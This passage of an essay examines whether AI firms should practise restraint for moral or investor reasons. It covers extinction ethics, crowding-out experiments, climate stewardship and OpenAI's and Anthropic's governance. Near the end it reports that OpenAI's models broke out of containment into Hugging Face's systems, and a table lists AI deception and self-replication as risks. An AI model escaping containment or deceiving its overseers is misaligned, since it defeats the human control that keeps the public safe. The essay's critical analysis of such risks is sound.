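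Other philosophers doubt that contractualism can support this claim so easily. Corey Katz distinguishes two readings of Scanlon's theory. On one, an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. On the other, an act is wrong only if it wrongs a particular person, and it is then unclear whether the agent has treated the woman of 2150 in a way that is unjustifiable to her. Some contractualists try to avoid the difficulty by considering types of people instead of individuals, such as whoever will be farming in 2150. *Navigating Nonidentity* examines two versions of this approach and finds both incompatible with central features of Scanlon's theory.

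#### Counting lives impersonally

Impersonal theories apply easily to Parfit's case because they rank outcomes by how well things go overall, regardless of who exists. On this view, depletion is worse if the people who live after it are less happy than those who would have lived after conservation, even though it is worse for nobody.

The best-known theory of this kind adds up everyone's well-being and counts the larger total as better. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion, while two trillion people with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have 2,000 billion. The theory therefore ranks the second world higher, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Using average well-being avoids this result, but implies that it can be wrong to have a very happy child merely because everyone else is even happier. Another version counts a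 life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some threshold. That can make it better to add a few miserable lives than a great many mildly good ones, since each mildly good life falls below the threshold. An impersonal theory protects future people better than investors' holdings do, but nobody has yet found one without implications that most people would reject.

### Extinction and its missing victims

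The hungry woman of 2150 exists in her scenario, so someone can ask whether Ledger wronged her. If Ledger causes human extinction, there is no such woman. The stronger the case that only real people can be wronged, the harder it is to explain why preventing all later generations would be wrong.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. A person who is never born has no objection that anyone must answer, because that person never exists.

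This is enough to condemn a firm that kills everyone, because the firm would wrong eight billion people, but it is not enough to condemn every kind of extinction. If everyone freely decided not to have children and lived out their lives contentedly, neither of the two remaining reasons would seem to apply.

Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. Finneron-Burns thinks the second war is worse mainly because of the deaths and distress of the last 1%. Shulman and Thornley report a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they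 added that life in the future would be much better than today. Many people may not think of later generations until someone mentions them.

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that we have reason to keep humanity going because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake. This reason does not depend on claims by the unborn. People might likewise want to save a language or a coral reef for its own sake, without wanting as many speakers or as much coral as possible. Frick doubts that we should try to maximise the number of happy lives, and this answer avoids the pressure towards ever larger populations.

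It does not settle how good the future has to be. Queen's University's summary of a paper by the philosopher Owen Clifton raises this problem for the view that a future's value is the sum of the happiness in it. Losing a utopia seems terrible in a way that losing a dystopia does not, yet a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness. Frick's view raises a related question, because humanity under permanent tyranny would still be humanity. Perhaps only certain ways of human life deserve protection, but a defender of that view would have to specify which ones.

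In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek object to the starting point that Frick and Finneron-Burns share, which sets aside the claims of merely possible people. But if possible people had claims to exist, the number of claimants would be unlimited, and every couple who stopped at two children would be denying some of their claims. Beard and Kaczmarek would need a further argument to show why those claims are weak when a couple decides to have no more children but strong when humanity faces extinction.

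Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that extinction would wrong the dead. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several botanists starved while guarding a collection of seeds they could have eaten, going far beyond their duty for the sake of later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that when people reasonably make such a sacrifice so that others can achieve a greater good, those others wrong them by failing to pursue it. Finneron-Burns questions whether this creates a duty to prevent extinction. Even if it does, the argument seems to give the botanists' disappointment too much weight in explaining why humanity should survive.

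It seems best to treat the two groups of future people differently. People who will exist whatever we do, or because of what we do, can be wronged if we leave them a ruined world. The airline example suggests that they can have a complaint even if our actions did not make them worse off. We probably cannot wrong people by preventing them from existing, since no one is there to miss out on the life. The reason to protect their existence must therefore be something else, such as the goodness of the lives they would lead or the value of humanity itself.

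Unlike directed duties, reasons of this kind cannot be waived by anyone. Suppose that every person alive understood Haven's run and freely agreed to it, and that it then painlessly killed them all. None of them could complain, since each had accepted the risk, and neither could the people who were never born. Finneron-Burns's reasons would then give little ground for objection. Anyone who still thinks it would have been wrong to stake humanity's future on the run must believe that part of the reason for restraint is owed to nobody, and that even the consent of everyone alive could not remove it.

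## Whether appeals to investors strengthen or weaken moral restraint

It is hard to persuade pension fund trustees that AI firms should show restraint if that restraint is owed to nobody. Some trustees may doubt that unborn people matter, others may think morality has no place in investment decisions, and all of them have a legal duty to look after their members' money. Supporters of the investor argument can therefore recommend it purely as an incentive for people whom better reasons do not persuade. But people who learn to think of safety as a financial matter may stop thinking of it as a moral one.

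### The case for using the argument anyway

People who disagree about morality can often agree about financial losses. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory that justifies the decision. Similarly, a Catholic, a utilitarian and a libertarian on the same board of trustees could all vote for safety audits at AI firms if each thought a catastrophe would ruin the fund. Alex Friedman was counting on this kind of agreement when he denied that his compact was a values initiative.

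Climate change has tested this hope, with mixed results. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?* (Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes, 2026) reports on workshops with more than 60 asset owners and managers, with $40–50 trillion in assets between them. Universal ownership theory had given such investors a financial reason to act. Yet US managers had clients with "diametrically opposed views" and saw high legal and reputational risks in calling climate action an investor's goal. Investors in Asia found the subject uncontroversial. A financial case evidently doesn't take an issue out of politics if people dispute the losses or suspect that somebody chose the figures for moral reasons.

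Investors also have power over firms because they elect directors, vote on executives' pay and decide whether to provide new capital. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network whose members manage over $128 trillion, thinks investors have not used this power much in AI policy. It observed that they were largely absent from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although they are used to managing risk with imperfect information. But the same power can work against safety. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 post from a research training programme, called investors' role in fuelling the race between AI firms unclear.

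Part of the defence is that a board should be less likely to abandon a duty when it has two reasons to keep it. Suppose Ledger's board will face 100 decisions in which a dangerous step looks profitable for the firm, and that on conscience alone it would give in 20 times. Someone then persuades the directors that recklessness would also ruin their investors. If this financial reason stops them in 50 of those cases, and conscience is as effective as before in the other 50, they will give in only 10 times.

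This assumes that the second reason leaves the first one alone. If directors who have come to see safety as a financial matter give in to 60% of the remaining temptations instead of 20%, they will give in 30 times, and the argument will have made things worse. In general, it does harm when

*m′ × (1 − f) > m*

where *m* is the share of temptations to which the board gives in on conscience alone, *f* the share in which the financial reason is enough by itself, and *m′* the share of the remaining cases in which the board gives in after it has heard the argument.

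If conscience alone fails to restrain directors in 20% of cases (*m* = 20%), adding a financial reason that is enough in 80 cases out of 100 can't increase the number of failures, even if the directors lose their consciences entirely. But if the financial reason is enough in only 10 cases, the public will be worse off if the failure rate in the other 90 rises from 20% to 23%. The worry that appeals to investors weaken conscience therefore depends heavily on how often the financial reason is enough in practice, which experiments on motivation can't establish alone.

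### Fines at the day-care centre

Economists call this kind of loss "motivation crowding-out". Richard Titmuss made the idea famous in a 1970 book on blood donation, arguing that payment drives away people who would have given blood out of generosity. The best-known experiment, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3 at the time, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled, and stayed high when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

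The popular reading is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, that the fine turned her time into something they could buy, and that the guilt didn't return when the fine was removed. This is what critics of the investor argument fear. But the economists also offered an explanation that doesn't involve any change of conscience. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre might do about lateness and may have feared something drastic. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was $3.

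There are also doubts about the data. The statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Freakonomics asks, "Why is there so much fraud in academia?"* (2024) quotes Nick Brown, who finds it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. Brown noticed that the number of children at each centre never seems to change. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had raised similar concerns, and according to Brown, the researchers promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres' staff but then lost the list of names. One reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which could be loose reporting.

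Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) tried to answer Rubinstein in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* by repeating the experiment and arranging for him to telephone the managers. They again used ten centres, six with a fine, this time for 18 weeks, and recorded each family's lateness. Late arrivals held steady at the four centres without a fine. At the other six, they rose, then rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before, so the fine may mostly have released people whose commitment was already weak. The follow-up is only a short draft by the same researchers.

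Readers of Gelman's post also discuss an online survey that points the other way. Respondents said they would be late less often if a day-care centre introduced a fine, and would go back to their old habits once it ended. This is a weak test, since few people would predict that a fine would make them ruder. The original result remains plausible but is less secure than its fame suggests.

The finding about fining parents who collect their children late applies only loosely to boardrooms. A fine changes what an act costs, while someone who appeals to investors' interests only points out a cost that already exists. A small penalty for unsafe AI would be a closer parallel, since a firm could come to regard it as the price of a licence. A director's objection to mass death is also presumably stronger than a parent's objection to keeping a teacher for an extra quarter of an hour, a minor wrong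 that many parents already half excuse.

### Appeals to money and appeals to morality

Two other experiments come closer, because they changed only the reasons people heard. Jan Willem Bolderdijk and colleagues reported one in *Nature Climate Change* in 2013. Signs at a petrol station offered drivers a free tyre check. Properly inflated tyres save fuel, which helps the environment and saves the driver money. More drivers took a coupon for the check when the sign mentioned the environment than when it mentioned money. The researchers' explanation was that people would rather see themselves as green than greedy. In a separate study, they found that people expected to feel better about acting on the environmental appeal than on the financial one.

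That is some evidence against assuming that money is the more persuasive reason, but it may not apply to pension trustees. The drivers stood to save only a few dollars, too little to make feeling greedy worthwhile. A trustee who protects a billion-dollar pension fund is looking after other people's retirement and can feel virtuous about it.

Laurel Evans and colleagues, in the same journal that year, tested whether a selfish reason for one good act makes people less likely to do others. In two laboratory experiments, some participants read that car-sharing saves money, some read that it helps the environment, and a control group read neutral information. The researchers then noted whether participants recycled their waste paper. Those who had read only the environmental reason recycled more than the control group. Those who had read the financial reason did not, even when, in the second experiment,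 they read it together with the environmental one.

The result for people given both reasons is awkward for anyone who wants to defend restraint on moral and financial grounds together, because it suggests that mentioning money can cancel the wider benefit of a moral appeal. For AI firms, that benefit would be care about harms that never affect investors' returns, such as AI surveillance of a minority. However, the people who read about money recycled about as often as those who read nothing relevant, so the results give no sign that the financial appeal raised or lowered their concern for the environment. The experiment also measured one trivial act, a few minutes later, among people with no responsibility for anyone.

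### Moral language inside companies

David Mayer and colleagues studied people much more like those at AI firms, namely employees who wanted their managers to act on a social issue. Their 2019 paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, *The Money or the Morals?*, combined experiments with a survey of employees' attempts to persuade managers. It found that moral language could work better than the financial arguments business schools commonly recommend, provided employees tied the moral language to the organisation's own values or mission. One reason was that managers expected to feel guilty if they refused.

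A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could use this advice directly, because both companies have published missions about benefiting humanity. The advice also weakens the practical defence, which rests on the idea that business people will listen to figures when they won't listen to morality. It is limited, though, because the issues in such studies usually cost a company little compared with abandoning its next model, and because an outside shareholder has no reason to feel bound by the company's mission.

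Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan studied how the business case for diversity comes across to the people it is supposed to help. They examined Fortune 500 companies' diversity statements and found that about 80% justified diversity by its benefits to the business, while fewer than 5% appealed to fairness. They then ran five experiments with more than 2,500 people, in which women, Black students and LGBTQ+ professionals read statements from a possible employer. LGBTQ+ professionals who read the business case expected to feel 11% less belonging than those who read the fairness case, and 27% less than those who read a statement with no justification.

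The comparison with AI is indirect, but it fits the farmer in Malawi fairly well. If she read that a company avoids endangering her because her death would cost its shareholders money, she could reasonably conclude that it would treat her differently if the cost fell. Employees who joined an AI firm to protect the public might conclude the same about their employer. However, the experiments measured what readers expected of a company, not how its managers then behaved. Even the fairness case did worse than no justification, so the results may partly show that people find it odd to hear reasons for something they thought was theirs by right.

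### Whether the argument persuades investors

None of these experiments involved a catastrophe or a pension fund, so evidence from investors themselves matters more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held its six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, and added 60 interviews. It asked what aims and actions investors could realistically pursue on AI, and what would help them do so. The turnout shows interest in the subject, but the questions presuppose that investors have a role, and most participants worked in stewardship teams, which influence companies through votes and meetings. Such people are easier to persuade than the colleagues who decide what to buy. The project also dealt mainly with publicly traded shares, so its findings apply less to privately held AI firms.

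Some investors do give the universal owner's reason for caring about AI. In PRI's podcast *The Responsibility of Investing*, Michael Yamoah, who talks to company boards on behalf of clients with over $2.4 trillion, says that AI will affect the whole economy and so every part of a universal owner's portfolio. However, the risks the programme covers are mostly energy use, job losses, cyberattacks and financial instability. Another guest, Chris Jurgens of the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, says investors are much more eager than able to act. Jurgens cites a survey of venture capital firms, which finance young companies, in which about 75% thought they were strong on environmental and social issues overall but only 14% rated their ability to deal with AI risk as good.

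According to Sodali's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI*, 26 of 65 major investment managers now set out what they expect of companies' AI governance, and another 15 report raising the subject with companies. Shareholder proposals on AI had drawn nearly twice the support of comparable environmental and social proposals, but none had succeeded. A proposal asking Apple to be more open about its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, according to Sustainable Investor.

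Catastrophe appears much less often. Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, says in its AI report that long-term risks are "virtually unknown" and that it will focus on short- and medium-term ones. That focus is sensible for a stewardship team, but it leaves out the rare, enormous losses that the investor argument depends on most.

Investors' fear of AI also competes with their enthusiasm for it. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutional investors, with over $17 trillion between them, in which 96% were putting money into AI-related opportunities and 75% expected a profound increase in productivity. So the argument has persuaded a fair number of investors that AI governance is their business, but there is little sign that it has persuaded many to accept lower returns to avoid a catastrophe. Share prices fell when AI leaders called for a slowdown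 in September 2026, but that doesn't settle the question.

### What universal owners achieved on climate change

Investors have tried to act as universal owners on climate change for longer than on any other issue. Gosling sets two conditions for universal ownership theory to justify action. The goal must plausibly improve the whole portfolio's risk-adjusted returns, and investors must be able to achieve it. The second condition requires that investors' action affects a company, that its managers respond by changing what they do, and that nobody else cancels out the change, for instance by selling the oil that the company left in the ground.

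The success rates Gosling collects from studies of engagement, in which investors press a company to change, look respectable at first.

| Who asked, and for what | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Investors, privately, about climate change | 10% |
| One asset manager, privately, about the environment | 22% |
| Shareholders, through public proposals on the environment | 45% |
| One activist fund, privately, about the environment | 53% |

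Groups of investors acting together succeeded nearly half the time. But in some studies the investor decided what counted as success, and success often meant that a company had published more information or set itself a goal. Where researchers measured environmental performance, the improvement was small. At best, a company ranked in the middle of a list of 100 would move up 10 to 15 places.

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. An index provider wrote to 300 companies, chosen at random from 1,227, and told them to set a science-based emissions target or lose their place in its climate indices. A year later, 21% had committed to one, compared with 15.7% of the companies that got no letter. The threat had a modest effect, on a request that required little of the companies. The sample left out the largest polluters that investors were already pressing, where a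 target would have mattered most.

The larger difficulty is that successful engagements tended to raise the target company's own returns or reduce its risks, so investors were mostly persuading companies to act in their own financial interest. Gosling, in *Why universal owners need modest objectives*, finds no evidence that engagement can make a company accept a lasting loss for the sake of its investors' wider portfolios, as universal ownership theory requires. Paul Rissman of Rights CoLab disputes in a rejoinder, *WWFD (what would a fiduciary do)?*, that owners should therefore set modest objectives.

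Even Docherty (2024), who supports universal ownership, acknowledges that direct engagement has so far failed to change market behaviour in a meaningful way. In *Universal ownership*, Docherty estimates that pollution and other external costs from just five companies reduce the performance of Norway's oil fund by about 0.36%, and wants such funds to include these costs when they value companies. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* calls stewardship "a very poor substitute for environmental regulation", partly because fund managers promise customers both a good conscience and ordinary returns, which leaves them unwilling to demand anything expensive.

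By 2026 many investors had reached a similar view. Gosling and colleagues conclude from their workshops that stewardship made companies more aware of climate change and better at reporting it, but did not materially change the path of emissions. They think it cannot do so without supportive government policy. Of 127 investors that had published climate targets under two leading frameworks, only five mentioned trying to influence public policy.

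Investors had real successes where the cost was low. They helped persuade oil and gas companies to measure and reduce methane leaks, and supported stricter methane rules in the United States and Europe. Refusing to lend also had some effect. Gosling describes a study in which power companies that relied on banks with strict coal policies became 41% more likely to close a coal plant early, although this raised the yearly closure rate only from about 3% to 4.5%.

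AI differs from climate change in ways that could help investors. Only a handful of firms can train the most capable models, whereas thousands emit carbon, so a small group of shareholders could in principle reach all of them. These firms also need enormous amounts of new capital, which gives investors more leverage. But the measures most like methane repair, such as audits, better security and incident reports, are cheap for an AI firm. Asking an AI firm to cancel a profitable training run is more like asking an oil company to stop drilling, and the climate record gives little reason to expect investors to succeed.

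### What large companies say about AI risk

If investors' concern were already changing companies, the first signs might appear in what companies tell investors. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each. The sample consisted of the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

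| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or spreading copies of themselves | 4 |
| AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals or values) | 2 |
| Companies or states racing at the expense of safety | 0 |
| Concentration of power | 0 |
| None of the 24 risks | 32 |

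A separate panel of 272 experts judged dangerous capabilities, racing and concentration of power to be among the five most severe risks. Across all the risks, there was no clear relation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. The companies that build general-purpose AI did somewhat better, but of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

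The study contains little about what companies do in response. Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported some action to reduce AI risks, but they rarely connected an action to a particular risk, so Saeri and colleagues abandoned their plan to match the two. An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents whether the four companies that mention dangerous capabilities are doing anything about them.

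A company may manage a risk it never mentions, so silence does not prove neglect. The study also covered only listed companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 does warn investors about catastrophic incidents, so firms that are about to sell shares to the public may speak more plainly. Still, the pattern counts against the investor argument, because universal owners are supposed to care about risks to markets, institutions and the public. Saeri and colleagues think it fits earlier findings that when disclosure is voluntary, companies report risks to their own finances and neglect these wider risks.

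Legal requirements may do better. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to similar European companies, after they had to start reporting them in their annual reports.

### When the numbers change

In climate investing, the financial reason itself also became uncertain. Gosling describes several models in which stricter climate policy lowers the value of a diversified portfolio. The manager of Norway's oil fund estimated that the costs of moving to a cleaner economy would cut the fund's value by 1% if warming reached 3°C, 4% if the world held it to 2°C, and 8% at 1.5°C. Physical damage at about 4°C of warming would take off only another 4%. On those figures, a purely financial investor should have hoped for less action on climate. A group of British actuaries and academics called such results implausible, and in another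 model, portfolios were worth over 60% more in an orderly 2°C world than in a 4°C one.

Like Ledger's directors, trustees who cared only about the portfolio would have had to change their minds each time they changed models. The same could happen with AI if a respected consultancy reported that catastrophe was less likely than people feared.

Some asset managers did retreat. Gosling and colleagues found them talking less about cutting emissions and more about adapting to a warmer world, and some had played down their firm-wide climate goals. Asset owners were more inclined to keep supporting emissions cuts as a way to protect their long-term returns. Many of the managers may never have had a moral commitment to cutting emissions, and political pressure in the United States would have pushed them to retreat anyway, so their retreat doesn't establish that financial language had weakened such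 a commitment.

The evidence that the investor argument erodes moral commitment is weaker than the evidence that it fails to change expensive conduct, because none of these studies measured directors' or trustees' moral commitment before and after they heard the argument. The climate record does give a rough idea of *f*, the share of temptations that the financial reason can stop by itself. That share may be quite high where safety is cheap, but it looks low where safety would cost the firm a great deal, and in those cases even a small loss of moral commitment would outweigh the argument's benefit.

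This suggests using the argument selectively. A fund that wants AI firms to accept outside audits can cite its portfolio with little risk, since the financial reason is probably sufficient. If it wants Ledger to give up a lucrative training run, it would do better to start with the people who might die and Ledger's stated mission, and to mention the fund's losses second, if at all. It could also say on the record that it would oppose the run even if the run were good for its portfolio, provided its trustees are willing to say so and the law allows them to act on that position.

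## Rules that exclude or balance investors' interests in safety decisions

A fund that opposes a dangerous training run has to persuade the firm's directors, and the law affects which reasons they may act on. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company serve stockholders' interests in that one company, as the court held when it dismissed McRitchie's case against Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a US company form whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's directors are also bound by a stricter rule that bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests at all in decisions about safety and security.

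### Excluding a reason and weighing it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described this kind of rule in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Most reasons count for or against doing something, and people weigh them against each other. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, a friend offers Ann an investment late in the evening and needs an answer by midnight. Ann is tired and doesn't trust her judgement, so she turns it down without concluding that the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own opinion of the offer, though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

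Another example is closer to OpenAI's case. Colin has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's education based only on the boy's interests. Colin wants to leave his job to write a book, but he will have to keep the job if he chooses an expensive school. He has promised not to let the book affect his decision, and the promise would bind him just as much if the book mattered twice as much to him. He can still ask whether the promise covers a particular decision.

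Stephen Perry later suggested that a person can have reason to give a consideration less weight than it seems to deserve without excluding it entirely. Exclusion is then the extreme case, where the weight is zero. This helps compare the two firms, because the law of public benefit corporations sets no weights. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give stockholders' financial interests a third of the total weight, or only a fifth.

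Take Ledger's step with a 1% risk of catastrophe. Investors expected to lose $0.6 trillion from the risk and everyone else $1.4 trillion. If the board gives investors' interests a weight of *w* and other people's the rest, it should go ahead when

*w* × (investors' gain − 0.6) > (1 − *w*) × 1.4

with all amounts in trillions of dollars. At the original gain of $1 trillion, a board that gave investors a third of the weight would refuse. The picture changes as the prize grows.

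| Weight on investors' interests | Gain above which the board goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One half | $2 trillion |
| One third | $3.4 trillion |
| One fifth | $6.2 trillion |
| None (excluded) | No gain is large enough |

Real boards don't put numbers on their reasons like this, but any board that gives money some weight will presumably accept a given danger for enough money. A board that excludes money can still take risks. If the step would also produce new medicines, the directors could compare the lives saved with the lives endangered, as they would for Haven's medical run.

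Excluding investors' interests also makes sense for Ann's reason. Directors who stand to please their investors may underestimate a danger without noticing, and telling them to weigh the money fairly doesn't help much if the money distorts their judgement.

### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and later created a business under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval it needed, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they allowed a different plan, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints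 every director of the business. The foundation owns 26% of the shares, Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors, employees and former employees own the rest.

On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is slightly stricter than Raz's definition, which lets Colin think about his book as long as he doesn't act on it. It's hard to see how anyone could enforce the difference.

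The rule appears to exclude the investor argument along with the profit motive. If a pension fund told OpenAI's directors that a catastrophe would ruin its members, the directors could not properly give that as their reason for caution, although they could give the harm to humanity. This makes very little practical difference, because a catastrophe that ruins pension funds will nearly always be bad for humanity too. The rule is also compatible with the managers' duty of trust towards investors, at least those who invested after it was public, since they knew about it when they invested.

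The words "any other interest" seem to exclude the interests of individual victims too. The farmer in Malawi counts as part of humanity, but a board could put her in danger while believing that it was benefiting humanity overall. So under this rule her protection no longer depends on investors' interests, but she still has no claim of her own.

How much the rule excludes depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Fried and Reiter think many AI projects probably involve such issues, which would give the rule a wide reach. The attorneys general define these issues to include all actions and decisions by members of the Foundation's safety committee. But OpenAI has not published its own interpretation, and a company could narrow the rule a good deal by classifying a release date as a commercial matter.

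Directors can also consider money as a means to the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI must release a model early because it needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that humanity will be safer if it does. This reason is formally about humanity, and it may sometimes be a good one, but it lets the board act as a profit-seeking board would while still complying with the rule.

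### The safety committee

Under the agreements, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit that release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

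There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. The lack of resistance could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays did it little harm.

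Not For Private Gain finds the rest of OpenAI's record much less encouraging. The company had already failed to contain its models before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the group could not establish whether the committee had known about those earlier failures. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but the group found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive.

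The two boards also overlap almost completely. The agreements give OpenAI a year from the restructuring to name a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. After ten months, it had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The same people therefore have to weigh investors' financial interests in ordinary business decisions but disregard those interests in safety decisions.

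Much of this criticism concerns missing information, and a committee can do good work that the public doesn't see. Not For Private Gain therefore asks for disclosure, including the wording that defines the committee's powers and an account of how it has used them. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the agreements also require, would be an obvious place for both.

### Anthropic's balance

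By contrast, Anthropic's directors have only the balancing duty of any public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. They must balance the other two interests against the company's public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty also applies to safety decisions. The directors therefore never have to ignore investors, and Fried and Reiter conclude that they could always put investors first.

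The law also requires little of directors. Under Delaware's statute, a director's balancing decision satisfies their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and decide in a way that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. According to Fried and Reiter, no court has yet explained how to balance the three interests when they conflict. A board could probably defend either taking Ledger's step or refusing it.

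Since the rule leaves so much open, it matters more who the directors are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board through a special share. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

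Through their company, Anthropic's seven founders will hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this share has no economic value and will lapse once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The founders also own ordinary shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

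Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given diversified investors much power to make the company careful. Anthropic warns buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote, so even a universal owner with billions of dollars' worth would have to rely on persuasion. OpenAI's outside investors have only slightly more power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation then picks the replacements.

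#### Profit and mission in the prospectus

Anthropic is fairly direct about the conflict between profit and mission. On the first page of its S-1, it tells investors that its directors must balance investors' financial interests against other interests, and refers them to the risk factors about its governance. It also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists within the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in a filing of roughly 300.

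Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The imbalance is hardly Anthropic's fault, since a prospectus exists to tell investors what might happen to their money. But it makes the filing a good example of the loss proxy, because human extinction appears there as a risk to an investment.

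Mowshowitz instead complains that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise, and predicts that pressure for profits will test that promise once the shares are on the market.

#### The training delay

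On 30 November 2026, five weeks after the filing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said the delay was to improve security and alignment (getting models to act as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

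Directors under a balancing rule are free to accept a delay like this, and investors would have almost no chance of overturning it in court. The directors could also have started on time. OpenAI had also slowed some of its training that summer, before restarting its largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. We would expect short pauses under either rule, and also from a board that cared only about its investors but feared a scandal, so they are weak evidence of the directors' reasons. A permanent refusal to build a very profitable model would be better evidence.

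### Employees and partners who own shares

OpenAI has tried a stricter rule than its present one. Before 2025, the nonprofit's directors controlled the business and seem to have had no duty except to the mission. On 17 November 2023 they fired Altman, apparently in part because they thought he was commercialising products too hastily and hiding things from them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. By 22 November the directors had given in, and all but one of those who had fired Altman soon left the board.

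*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses this episode to adapt Hart and Zingales's theory of how companies lose their concern for others. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, but they paid employees and technology companies partly in equity. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they share in future profits and also provide things the firm needs to operate. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

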